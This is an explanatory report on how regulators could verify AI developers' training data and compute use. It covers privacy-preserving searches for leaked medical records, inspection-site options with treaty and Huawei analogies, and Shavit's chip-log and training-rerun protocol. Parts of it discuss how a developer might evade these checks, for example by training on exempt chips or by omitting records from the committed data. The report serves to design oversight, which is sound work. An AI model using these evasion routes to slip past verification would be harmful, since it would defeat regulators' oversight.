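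For the medical search, the program should accept only the whole list. The hospital could sign the list, and the program could reject any unsigned one. A minimum length isn't enough, because an inspector could add 9,999 invented records to Jane Doe's record. The program should also search each data set only once. Otherwise, the inspector could obtain a second signed list without Jane Doe's record. If the answer changed from "match" to "no match", he would know that her record was in the data.

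### Adding noise to counts

Some questions need a number as an answer, such as how many patients' records a data set contains. Comparing exact numbers can reveal private facts about individuals. If 413 patients in the data have a rare disease, and 412 of them live outside a certain village, then one villager has it.

Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the answer. Let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible answers. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

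Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can therefore multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε (ε is epsilon). The smaller ε is, the less an answer can reveal about that person.

One patient changes a count of patients by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, so the released number is off by 10 on average and within 30 of the truth about 95 per cent of the time. A true count of 4,213 might come out as 4,221, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, Jane Doe's presence raises the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent.

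Repeated questions weaken this protection. Someone who asks for the same count ten times and averages the answers cuts the typical error to about a third. In the formula, the ten factors of e^0.1 multiply to e^1, or about 2.72, so ten queries at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1.

The data owner therefore sets a total limit, called a privacy budget, and stops answering once the queries have used it up. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that enforces such a budget on the company's marketing analysts. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* explains that, in an approved query, the researcher can write the noise into the program and the owner can set the budget. Both sides then have to track how much of the budget the queries have used.

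A privacy budget is meaningful only if it states the period it covers. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* describes a data release that used 0.44 on each of up to six measures per user, or 2.64 a day. Over thirty days that adds up to 79, a level at which the formula guarantees practically no privacy. Quarterly inspections would cause the same problem if each had a new budget, so one budget should cover the whole life of the data set.

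Adding noise to the answer doesn't work when an inspector is looking for one forbidden file. The true count is 0 or 1, so an error of 10 in either direction hides the difference. Noise also makes a yes/no answer unreliable. At ε = 0.1, a test that caught the file nine times in ten would also wrongly flag an innocent developer almost nine times in ten. Better software couldn't fix this, because differential privacy makes the answer nearly independent of any one record, and the inspector needs an answer that depends on one record.

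Noise works well for rules about proportions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) simulates a 5 per cent limit on medical items in each pass through the training data. An auditor checks the limit with cryptographic proofs instead of reading the examples. With millions of items, noise that shifted the count by 10 would hardly ever change the result. A search for listed records needs an exact answer, so the patients' protection must come from the signed list and the single search.

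### After a failed check

A "fail" is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a breach. In EleutherAI's trial, only 21 per cent of the documents that the influenza search flagged were among the known relevant ones, and for RSV the figure was 11 per cent. If every failed check gave the regulator access to the whole training set, the regulator could easily get that access by running a sloppy search.

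The parties should therefore agree on the next steps before the first search. In the EU, the Commission could write them into the conditions of its access decision. For the medical records, they might look like this:

| Step | Who sees more | What they see | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on the same committed data | Nobody | Only whether the result is the same | Automatic |
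| Release a count | Inspector and developer | Number of matches and hashes of the files concerned | Automatic |
| Ask for an explanation | Developer | The flagged passages in its own data | Inspector, with a deadline |
| Read the matches | One named outside expert | The flagged passages, with names hidden, on a screen in the protected environment | A senior official outside the inspection team |
| Examine the source | Named experts | Whole files and the records of where they came from | A judge or independent tribunal |

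The inspector would move to the next step only if the previous one didn't answer the question. Many cases should end with the developer's explanation, for example that a newspaper had published the passage. Asking for that explanation tells the developer which passages in its data match real patient records, so the developer should have to restrict access to those files at once. The inspector shouldn't authorise the last two steps himself, because he is the one who wants to see more.

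If chip-hours are missing from the record of training runs, the inspector can limit his investigation to the machines for longer. He first learns which cluster and weeks the gap falls in, then sees the list of jobs, and then the code and settings of the suspicious ones. As a last resort, he can have part of the training rerun and compare the results.

The developer must also keep the evidence during the inspection, because a deleted file can't be recovered from its hash. This duty should cover the committed training data and job records, but not users' chats. Otherwise, a failed search for medical records could require the developer to keep conversations that users had deleted, as the order in the New York Times case forced OpenAI to do.

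## Choosing where the check takes place

Two of the steps that may follow a failed check let outside experts examine a developer's files. The computer they use must be in someone's building, and whoever controls that building can copy a disk, swap a cable or refuse entry. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state with physical access to the hardware might defeat even confidential computing, by extracting data or by adding code that changes how the system behaves. A company or regulator with access to the server room might be able to do the same.

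### Five possible sites

| Site | Who controls the hardware | Who could leak | Who could falsify the result | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's premises | Regulator | Its staff, or hackers who break in | Regulator | A secure building and a copy of the data | Material of low sensitivity, such as job records |
| Developer's site, under restricted access | Developer | Inspectors, from memory or notes | Developer | Travel and disruption | Things that can't move, such as chips and power meters |
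| Centre the developer pays for and the state oversees | Developer, through the centre's staff | The centre's staff | Developer, by putting pressure on the centre | Permanent specialist staff, at the developer's expense | One large company with many products to examine |
| Facility run by a third party | Operator | Operator | Operator | Fees, which several developers can share | Both sides already trust the same operator |
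| Facility overseen jointly | Neither side alone | Both sides' staff acting together, or one side exploiting a flaw the other missed | The same | Double checks of every machine, and long negotiations | Valuable secrets and little trust |

In all five places, the developer supplies the files and could supply false ones. Wherever the check takes place, the inspector therefore needs hashes that the developer handed over before it knew what the test would be, and some evidence that the hashed files are the ones the chips used.

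Inspectors trust the computer most, and developers trust it least, when the check takes place on the regulator's premises. This option also puts several companies' secrets in one place. An office that held the weights of three frontier models would attract at least as much interest from foreign intelligence services as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network.

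When the check takes place at the developer's site, the developer can watch what the inspector carries out, but the inspector has to trust that the developer's screen shows the real files. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read source code this way, in tightly controlled rooms, as Harack and colleagues note.

A neutral facility is a site whose computers both the inspector and the developer trust, either because a third party runs it or because both sides oversee it. If a third party runs it, both sides depend on a single operator, who could betray either of them. Under joint oversight, nothing normally enters or leaves unless both sides agree. Harack and colleagues, who write mostly about rival states, would put such a facility in a country aligned with neither side. They suggest each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if it feared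 an attack.

A domestic regulator can't so easily use a facility in a neutral country. If the facility is on the regulator's own territory, the police can always enter, and the developer has to rely on the courts and on equipment that shows tampering. The right to wipe also creates a problem, because a developer that expected to fail the check could use it to destroy the evidence. The rules would therefore have to make the developer keep its originals and treat an unexplained wipe as a failed check. For domestic use, Harack and colleagues propose that the regulator build its own "neutral" facility and let industry and civil society groups verify it. The regulator could then credibly show that it has no means of exposing private data.

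The computers needn't be expensive by industry standards. Suppose the inspector reruns a thousandth of a reported training run to check the developer's records. For a run of 10^26 operations, that takes 10^23 operations, or about three days on 1,000 H100-class chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and cabling, the cluster would cost $40 million, which is 1 per cent of the price of the invented developer's fleet. The search for medical records needs no AI chips. Seventeen trillion tokens of text take up about 70 terabytes, and twenty ordinary servers that each read a gigabyte a second could search them in about an hour, though a search that allows for altered words would take longer. Staff probably cost more than the machines, since two teams have to examine everything that one team would otherwise buy and plug in.

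### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it may manage the inspectors' access, and Part X of the convention's Verification Annex lists ways to do so. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to enter. It may also limit sample analysis to whether chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the covered item has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for instance by partly uncovering it.

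Random selection would suit a data centre well. If one server rack in twenty held undeclared chips, an inspector who opened sixty racks at random would have a less than 5 per cent chance of missing all of them. The inspector could do this without reading any files, and the developer could keep the other few thousand racks closed.

It is hard to say how well managed access works against a host with something to hide. OPCW inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The organisation's best-known breach of secrecy came from a different kind of mission, which looked into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. After internal documents about the alleged attack reached the public, the OPCW's investigators concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality.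 Both had accepted that duty when they took the job, much as experts appointed by the European Commission do.

Evidence at an AI site can be destroyed faster and carried away more easily than evidence of chemical weapons. The convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. Many chemicals leave traces that survive a hurried clean-up, whereas a developer could delete a training set in minutes. Inspectors may watch the exits and check goods vehicles, but they may not search people leaving, who could carry out a trillion-weight model on a pocket-sized drive. An AI inspector who gets access after 108 hours can therefore learn something from the racks, which are hard to move, but should trust the files only if they match hashes the inspector already has.

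### Inspecting a warhead through an information barrier

Britain and Norway tried managed access in a setting with more dangerous secrets. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. British staff played hosts from "Torland", a nuclear-armed country, and Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors were preparing to monitor the dismantling of warheads, so they had to get to know a storage building, the containers that would hold the parts, and the places where they might put seals and a radiation detector.

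The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture. They got no building plans, and the hosts described the building so ambiguously that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. Because the inspectors couldn't move around freely, they couldn't tell whether somebody might divert material through another route. The hosts also wouldn't discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or the detector would work on them, or whether the hosts could fool the measurement. Fire and explosives rules also cut the inspectors' time inside.

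An AI developer could reproduce this failure without lying. Suppose it lets the inspector search a folder named "training data" but declines to explain how text travels from storage to the chips. The inspector finds no medical records, but he can't tell whether a second folder fed the same run because he doesn't know the route, just as the Norwegians didn't know the building. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend long discussions before any visit, several visits, and written procedures with agreed definitions, so that the result doesn't depend on the host's mood. They also recommend asking why each fact is secret. A host might show inspectors where its guards are posted and move them afterward, but it can't redesign a warhead after revealing the design. Similarly, a developer might reveal how its data move, which it can change later, while keeping the data hidden.

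The two countries had more success with the detector. Each isotope (variety) of plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so an instrument can measure how much of each is present. Because the exact mixture in a warhead may be secret, the countries built an information barrier that compares the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 with an agreed threshold and shows only "pass" or "fail". They designed it together from standard commercial components, and it runs on batteries.

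The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) gave two prototypes their first field test in June 2009, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. At that stage the project used substitutes for plutonium. In 2012, the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in samples of hundreds of grams, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, watched. It then improved the calculation and tested it on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. By 2015, the instrument could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a real facility.

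The paper reports no leak, but the project involved little that could have leaked. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the partners never discussed or used information that could help anyone build one. The project is therefore good evidence that two parties can design a measuring instrument together, but much weaker evidence that the instrument would protect a real secret from a partner who wanted it.

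A warhead inspector needs only one ratio, and physics determines the signal. The hypothetical developer's training data are 70 terabytes of text in many formats, and the developer can rewrite any of it. An AI information barrier therefore needs a program that reads almost all the data but reveals very little of it. That program would be longer than one that checks a ratio, so it would have more places to hide a leak. However, practising with files is much easier than practising with plutonium. The two sides could test the barrier on a thousand mock data sets, half of them with planted records, before using it on real secret data.

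### Matching Huawei's code to Huawei's equipment

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, has paid for inspection of itself on a larger scale than any AI developer has so far. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Specialists there examine the company's products, including their source code, for weaknesses that could endanger British networks. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre when the HCSEC Oversight Board published its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). In 2020 ownership passed to a separate company, which Huawei still indirectly owned.

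A board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has overseen the work since 2014. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). All staff need the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits work under escort until they get it, typically for six months. The centre produced 30 reports that year despite the pandemic, including 24 on single products and five on whole installations at network operators.

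The specialists found many defects. In 2019 the board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, Li and Soo wrote in the *South China Morning Post*. It blamed the defects on poor engineering and ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. A year later, according to Converge Digest, the board described a flaw of "national significance" and had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its promised reforms. For 2020 it reported progress on individual problems but no overall improvement in quality. There is no well-known case of Huawei's code leaking from Banbury.

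The hardest problem was to show that the code inspected in Banbury was the code running in the phone networks. Inspectors read source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the binary that the networks run. If the same source code always produces the same binary, an inspector can compile it, hash the result and compare that with the hash of the installed binary. If the compiler adds the date, or the manufacturer uses slightly different tools, the hashes differ even when nobody has tampered with the code, so inspectors can't tell from the hashes whether a change is malicious. An early board report, quoted by Capacity Media, gave the NCSC's aim as "repeatable builds" for all products deployed in the UK, so that the centre could routinely make this comparison. In its report for 2020, a decade after the centre opened, the board was still recording "progress on binary equivalence"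 as it worked through problems from earlier reports.

For AI, part of this problem is easier. A deployed model's weights are a file, so the inspector can use hashes to check whether the weights he tested are the ones serving customers, though he needs attestation or something like it to know which file the servers loaded. But the weights don't show what data went into them, and retraining the model won't show this either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a second training run on clean machines would not produce an identical model, so a hash mismatch proves nothing. One reason is rounding. If a chip rounds every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 10 and then adding another 0.4 gives 10. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1, which brings the total to 11. Thousands of chips add up their results in a slightly different order each time, and the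 differences grow.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* suggests checking data preparation and training separately. Preparing the data gives the same result every time, so an inspector can check it with ordinary hashes. Training results vary even between honest reruns, so the inspector would have to establish by how much and accept any result within that range. This leaves some room for cheating, and how much is an open question. The medical search, which concerns the prepared data, is therefore more reliable than a check of the training run.

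Banbury also shows that a regulator can lose some of its freedom to choose what to inspect when the inspected company holds the contract. Without that freedom, it will eventually inspect what the company prefers. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence for 2020 and made four observations, including that a letter of authority to the centre had come late. The board was satisfied that the arrangements had worked. But it also reported that a contractual issue, caused by uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill, had in practice limited the NCSC's "vital" freedom to choose which products the centre analysed.

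Ten years of inspection also didn't settle the political question. In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had made the company's chip supply uncertain. A developer that pays for a centre like this shouldn't expect permanent market access in return.

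### Statistical data rooms in the United States

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers let American researchers work with confidential records about people and businesses. There are more than thirty of them, mostly at universities. The host institution provides a secure room, and the data stay on servers that the Census Bureau controls. To use Census data, a researcher submits a proposal, passes a background check and swears a lifelong oath of secrecy. Breaking the oath can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Researchers can see individual records inside the room, but they can't take out a table or a single coefficient until a reviewer has checked that it doesn't identify anyone.

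This kind of review has controlled the release of results for decades, and no leak from one of the rooms seems to have become public. One weakness is that reviewers judge results as they arrive, while an attacker can combine them. The Census Bureau's own researchers demonstrated this with published tables from the 2010 census, which the bureau had protected by its usual methods. They reconstructed the exact block, age, sex, race and ethnicity of about 46 per cent of the population, then used commercial data to confirm the identities of about 17 per cent. This is another reason to apply a privacy budget to any counts that an inspection releases.

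The Census Bureau holds the data, runs the servers and reviews the results. It generally wants the research to succeed and has no motive to give the researcher false data, but an AI developer might have a motive to give an inspector false data. If a developer reviewed every result before release, it could also block an embarrassing one by calling it a privacy risk. An inspection therefore needs a reviewer who answers to both sides and a rule that a "fail" result is always released.

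### How ready the sites are

Researchers have rated most of these options, usually with treaties between rival states in mind. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives each mechanism it covers a feasibility rating and a number of years. The table shows both assessments alongside the judgements of Baker and colleagues and of Harack and colleagues.

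| Source | Inspecting sites and people | A data centre both sides trust |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Physical inspections could start immediately; inspectors reviewing code: medium, 1–2 years | Medium, 1–6 years |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation | Small trusted clusters are an open challenge |
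| Harack and colleagues | Human assessors could fill gaps but can't have their memories wiped | Construction could plausibly start at once, but some security problems have no publicly known robust solution |
| Ansari | Currently deployable | Checking training records on a jointly trusted cluster requires research and development |

These numbers are rough estimates. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. The estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart, who made them, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The paper also rates rerunning parts of a training run "medium", at one to five years. It rates keeping a detailed training record,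 with the code, settings, data and intermediate weights needed to repeat a run, "high", at less than a year. A regulator could therefore require developers to keep the records now and build the place to check them later.

The label "currently deployable" needs a similar caution. Ansari grades physical inspection this way because it faces no technical obstacle, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. He cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring to catch active deception. Its designers think that level isn't feasible yet. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had already noted in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that visits to data centres could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept some log of their activity.

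*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only three include rerunning declared work. Inspectors may be more common because they are closer to ready for use, or just because they are familiar from other treaties. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that cause most of the delay in setting up a joint facility.

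A domestic regulator should have an easier time than these ratings suggest. It is inspecting a company, which probably can't rebuild a chip in secret as a great power might, and it can fine the company or summon its engineers as witnesses. Protecting private data doesn't get easier to the same degree, because a foreign intelligence service would be just as interested in a domestic facility full of model weights.

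### A choice for the invented developer

For the developer with 100,000 chips, the regulator should use two sites. The chips are in the data centres, so inspectors should visit those under managed access, with screens off and papers put away. They would open randomly chosen racks, compare the chip count with the declared fleet and read the power meters. These visits could start this year. Any check that involves reading files should take place at a jointly overseen facility with about 1,000 AI chips and a few dozen ordinary servers. Programs there would compare the job records with the fleet's chip-hours, rerun random pieces of the reported runs and search the training data for the listed medical records.

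The choice of location depends more on the medical records than on the model weights. The search compares the hospital's private list with the developer's private data, and the hospital has as much reason to keep its list out of the developer's building as the developer has to keep its data out of the regulator's. A third-party operator could host both and would be quicker to set up, but the hospital, the developer and the regulator would all have to trust the same firm, as would patients who have never heard of it. In a jointly overseen facility, an outsider who distrusts one of the parties can at least rely on the other to have checked.

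A centre on the Huawei model would be the easiest to fund and staff, and it might be good enough for a regulator that supervised only one developer. But its funding would depend on a contract, so a developer that disliked a question could delay a payment or renegotiate the terms. The state should therefore fund the joint facility through a compulsory levy on every developer above the reporting threshold.

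The facility could take years to build, and the records might already be in the training data. In the meantime, the inspector could bring a small set of servers to the developer's site after both sides have examined them, as Britain and Norway did with their detector, and run only the medical search there. The hospital's list would have to be encrypted in transit, and the developer would control the power, the room and the cable that delivers the data. A "fail" would still be useful, since a developer has no reason to fake one, but a "pass" would deserve less trust until the inspector could confirm that the cable had delivered all the data.

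## Running a check in a neutral facility

Baker and colleagues divide control of a jointly overseen facility so that the inspector can trust the computers and the developer can trust that its data stays inside. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room. People the developer trusts control an outer room around it, where they block stray signals, supervise the operators and check everyone who leaves. If the inspector's computers contained a hidden transmitter, its signal would still have to get through the developer's shielding. Somebody could bribe a guard, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

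### Building the facility and emptying it afterwards

For a facility with 1,000 working chips, the two sides could buy 1,200 out of a larger commercial shipment and draw lots. They would install 1,000, take 100 apart, and keep 100 sealed as spares and to examine if someone later discovers a new kind of tampering. A saboteur wouldn't know which chips were going to the facility, so they would have to alter a large part of the shipment.

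Baker and colleagues propose random tear-downs of this kind for monitoring devices. If someone had tampered with 30 of the 1,200 chips, taking 100 apart would have about a 93 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If only one had been altered, the chance would be one in twelve. At the $30,000 a chip they cite, the tear-downs would cost $3 million.

Neither side should control which chips are selected. Each side can pick a secret random number, give the other a hash of it, and reveal the number after both hashes have been exchanged. The sum of the two numbers then determines the selection. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol between the two sides to generate random numbers for their network device.

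A single altered part could do the most damage in the machines that check hashes and release results. Those machines can be simple enough for both sides to examine completely. Harack and colleagues also suggest having three independently designed systems, one from each side and one from a third party, compute the same fingerprints, with an alarm if the results differ. For equipment that needs elaborate tests, they propose a workshop where engineers from both sides examine it together, so that neither side is ever alone with it.

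The finished cluster has an air gap, meaning no cable or radio link connects it to the outside world. This prevents a program inside from sending weights over a network and a hacker from breaking in over one. Harack and colleagues warn that electromagnetic signals, sound and people are much harder to control than network cables, which are easy to leave out. They add that readings of a chip's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can leak data even if the chip has confidential computing. The room therefore needs metal shielding and something like a bank of batteries to smooth out the power draw that a meter outside could record.

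Files arrive by courier on encrypted drives, and the keys travel separately. The sender can lock each key so that only one machine in the facility can open it, which makes stolen drives useless. Anything that leaves the facility is encrypted twice, once with each side's key, so neither side can read a copy without the other's consent. Harack and colleagues mention a version with a third key for a neutral party. In the invented case, the hospital should hold a key to its own list of medical records and release that key only for the search program it has approved.

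Numbered seals on racks, cases and unused sockets show whether anyone has opened them since the last joint check. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors can raise an alarm between checks. The parties have to place these devices so that they detect someone touching a cable but don't record what is on a screen. Seals can't prevent tampering, so the rules should require the parties to stop the check if a seal is broken.

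Vetted operators work in pairs, one from each side, and leave phones and drives outside, which keeps either one from secretly plugging in a device. They could still remember what they see, so their screens should show job numbers and progress bars but no training text. When a chip fails, both sides watch as it is replaced with a sealed spare.

The result leaves through a single release gate, where the developer's guards can check that it contains only an answer in the agreed form. A fixed release time, such as noon the next day, prevents a program from hiding a message in its finishing time.

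After the check, the two sides clear the machines so that nobody can recover the data later. Shavit wants a cluster with no persistent storage, but a search through 70 terabytes of text will probably need disks. The machines can encrypt everything they write to disk with a key held only in working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. The staff then shred the drives. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, drives for 70 terabytes cost $1,400, which is too little to justify a dispute over whether they were wiped properly.

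### From a chip's log to a verdict

Shavit designed a protocol in 2023 that uses such a facility, which he calls a trusted cluster, to check a developer's account of its training runs. It works like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip, saves a copy of the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and logs a hash of that copy.
2. The developer keeps a training record of every run, including intermediate weights, called checkpoints.
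3. The developer periodically gives the inspector the logged hashes, together with hashes of the training records that account for them.
4. The inspector examines some chips, chosen at random, to confirm that their logs match the report. He also picks the segments of the training records that he wants to test.
5. The inspector gives the facility the hashes, and the developer gives it the files. The facility's computers hash the files and confirm that they match.
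6. The computers load a checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the weights they get with the weights on record.
7. If the record passes, compliance programs test it against the rules, for instance by adding up the operations or running the finished model through a benchmark.
8. Only the verdict leaves. A "fail" starts an investigation.

The log on the chip gives the inspector a reference that the developer can't change later. A large model has so many weights that a different training run would almost never produce the same values by accident. So if a training record leads to the logged weights, it is probably the true record or close to it. The snapshots have to come at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one.

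A single chip holds only a slice of a large model, so its log covers only that slice. The facility has to rebuild the whole model and then cut out the same slice for comparison.

The first step still has two unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights, but different training programs put them in different parts of memory. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Until there is one, he would exempt a fraction of the chips from logging. The inspector's conclusions would then cover only the other chips, and a developer could hide training by running it on the exempt ones.

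### How many chips to examine

The inspector needs to examine only enough chips to catch one from each large run. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number, s, for each monitoring period:

s ≥ (T_m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

Here p is the detection probability the inspector wants, H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and C is the number of chips in the fleet. T is the length of the run in days, T_m is the length of the monitoring period, and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The quantity q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and logged a snapshot of it.

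In one example, a fleet has 100,000 chips and a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations lasts 30 days. The monitoring period is also 30 days, with 0.1 snapshots a day and a 90 per cent chance of detection. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second does 8.64 × 10^19 a day.

- The run needs 1.27 × 10^26 / 8.64 × 10^19 = 1.47 million chip-days, or 49,000 chips for 30 days. That is 49 per cent of the fleet.
- A chip has logged at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−3) = 0.950.
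- So q = 0.49 × 0.950 = 0.466, and ln(1 − q) = −0.627.
- Since ln(0.1) = −2.303, s = 2.303 / 0.627 = 3.7.

The inspector therefore has to examine 4 chips a month. Shavit's table gives 60 a year for this case, or about 4.9 a month, apparently because it replaces ln(1 − q) with −q, which yields 2.303 / 0.466 = 4.9. This approximation is accurate only when q is small.

An inspector who doesn't know how long the run will take should still plan to examine sixty a year, or five a month, because the developer decides the length. If the developer spreads the same run over a year, it needs only about 4,000 chips, and the exact equation then gives 4.85 a month.

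The equation assumes the chips work at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent, the year-long run would use about 10,000 chips, and two examinations a month would be enough.

A snapshot from before the run passed the threshold doesn't show a breach, however, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold (2H). To catch runs just above the threshold, the inspector must use half the threshold in the equation. For the invented developer's threshold of 10^26, again with chips at full speed, that comes to 13 chips a month.

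Smaller runs are far harder to catch. For the same fleet, Shavit's table lists 771 examinations a year for a run of about 10^25 operations and 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Several companies could also share one secret run, each using only a small part of its fleet. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as if they belonged to one owner. For runs of 10^25 operations and a world stock of 10 million faster chips, he estimates 232,000 examinations a year. If each inspector did a thousand a year, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

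### Sending chips to a neutral inspection site

In each examination, the inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one he drew, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Reading the logs remotely would be cheaper, but an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from someone holding it.

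The inspector can run the check in the developer's data centre, under the managed access that chemical plants use, or the developer can send the chips out. AI chips usually sit in removable servers, so staff can pull one out, remove its storage drives and ship the rest to a neutral inspection site. The server then carries no training text, and the chip's working memory empties when it loses power. The log has to remain after the power is cut, so the firmware should keep it in a small permanent memory on the chip, one of the two places Shavit suggests.

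A neutral facility suits a developer that doesn't want inspectors walking past its racks, but it also gives the developer time alone with the chip after the draw. The inspector could shorten that time by announcing the serial numbers in the morning and having a courier seal the servers the same day. Both sides should attend the examination, because the developer will want to put the chip back to work and won't trust it if strangers have handled it unobserved.

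### Rerunning parts of a training run

After using the chips' logs to find a training record, the inspector has to check whether the record is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the facility repeats selected segments. Shavit takes this method from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for a model's owner to prove that it had trained the model.

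Let W_i be the checkpoint at step i of the training run and W_(i+k) the checkpoint k steps later. The facility starts from W_i, trains for k steps on the recorded data and gets its own version, W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two lists of weights. To calculate it, the program subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The tolerance, ε (epsilon), is the largest distance the parties will accept.

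If a fraction p of the segments is false, n random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1 per cent are false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing, and 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false segment, however long the record is. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to fingerprints of network traffic, where 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent probability.

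The length of the record doesn't affect the odds, but the number of checkpoints affects the cost. Spacing checkpoints farther apart saves disk space but leaves longer segments to repeat. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up about 12 terabytes if it includes the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. The table assumes a run of 10^26 operations, drives at $20 a terabyte and a facility with 1,000 chips.

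| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Cost of drives | Time to rerun 300 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 petabytes | $240,000 | 2.4 years |
| 10,000 | 120 petabytes | $2.4 million | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 1.2 exabytes | $24 million | 9 days |

With 10,000 checkpoints, an inspector who reran a thousandth of the run would test ten segments and notice a 1 per cent falsification less than one time in ten. Shavit suggests that the inspector could ask the developer to recompute finer checkpoints for chosen segments on its own machines. The facility might then repeat only a few steps from each segment, though it could miss a forgery in the steps it skipped.

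Rerunning is a poor way to look for the medical records. If they all sit in one segment out of 10,000, 300 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it. Even if it is checked, the segment might pass, because leaving out the medical records could shift the weights by less than the tolerance. Shavit counts a training record as false only if it differs substantially from the original, and ten thousand medical records in 17 trillion tokens are not a substantial difference. So a developer that trained on the medical records but left them out of the committed copy might pass both the search and the rerun.

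### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

Rounding makes results differ slightly even when a segment is rerun honestly, but the differences stay small because each segment is short and starts from a stored checkpoint. The parties could choose the tolerance, ε, by rerunning a few segments they know to be genuine and measuring how much the results differ. Honest developers will fail the check if ε is too low, and cheating could go undetected if it is too high.

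The differences get worse if the facility uses a different type of chip from the developer's. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared three types of GPU, the kind of processor that most AI training uses. Training produced different results on each, even with the same software version and random seed, and with settings meant to make every calculation repeatable.

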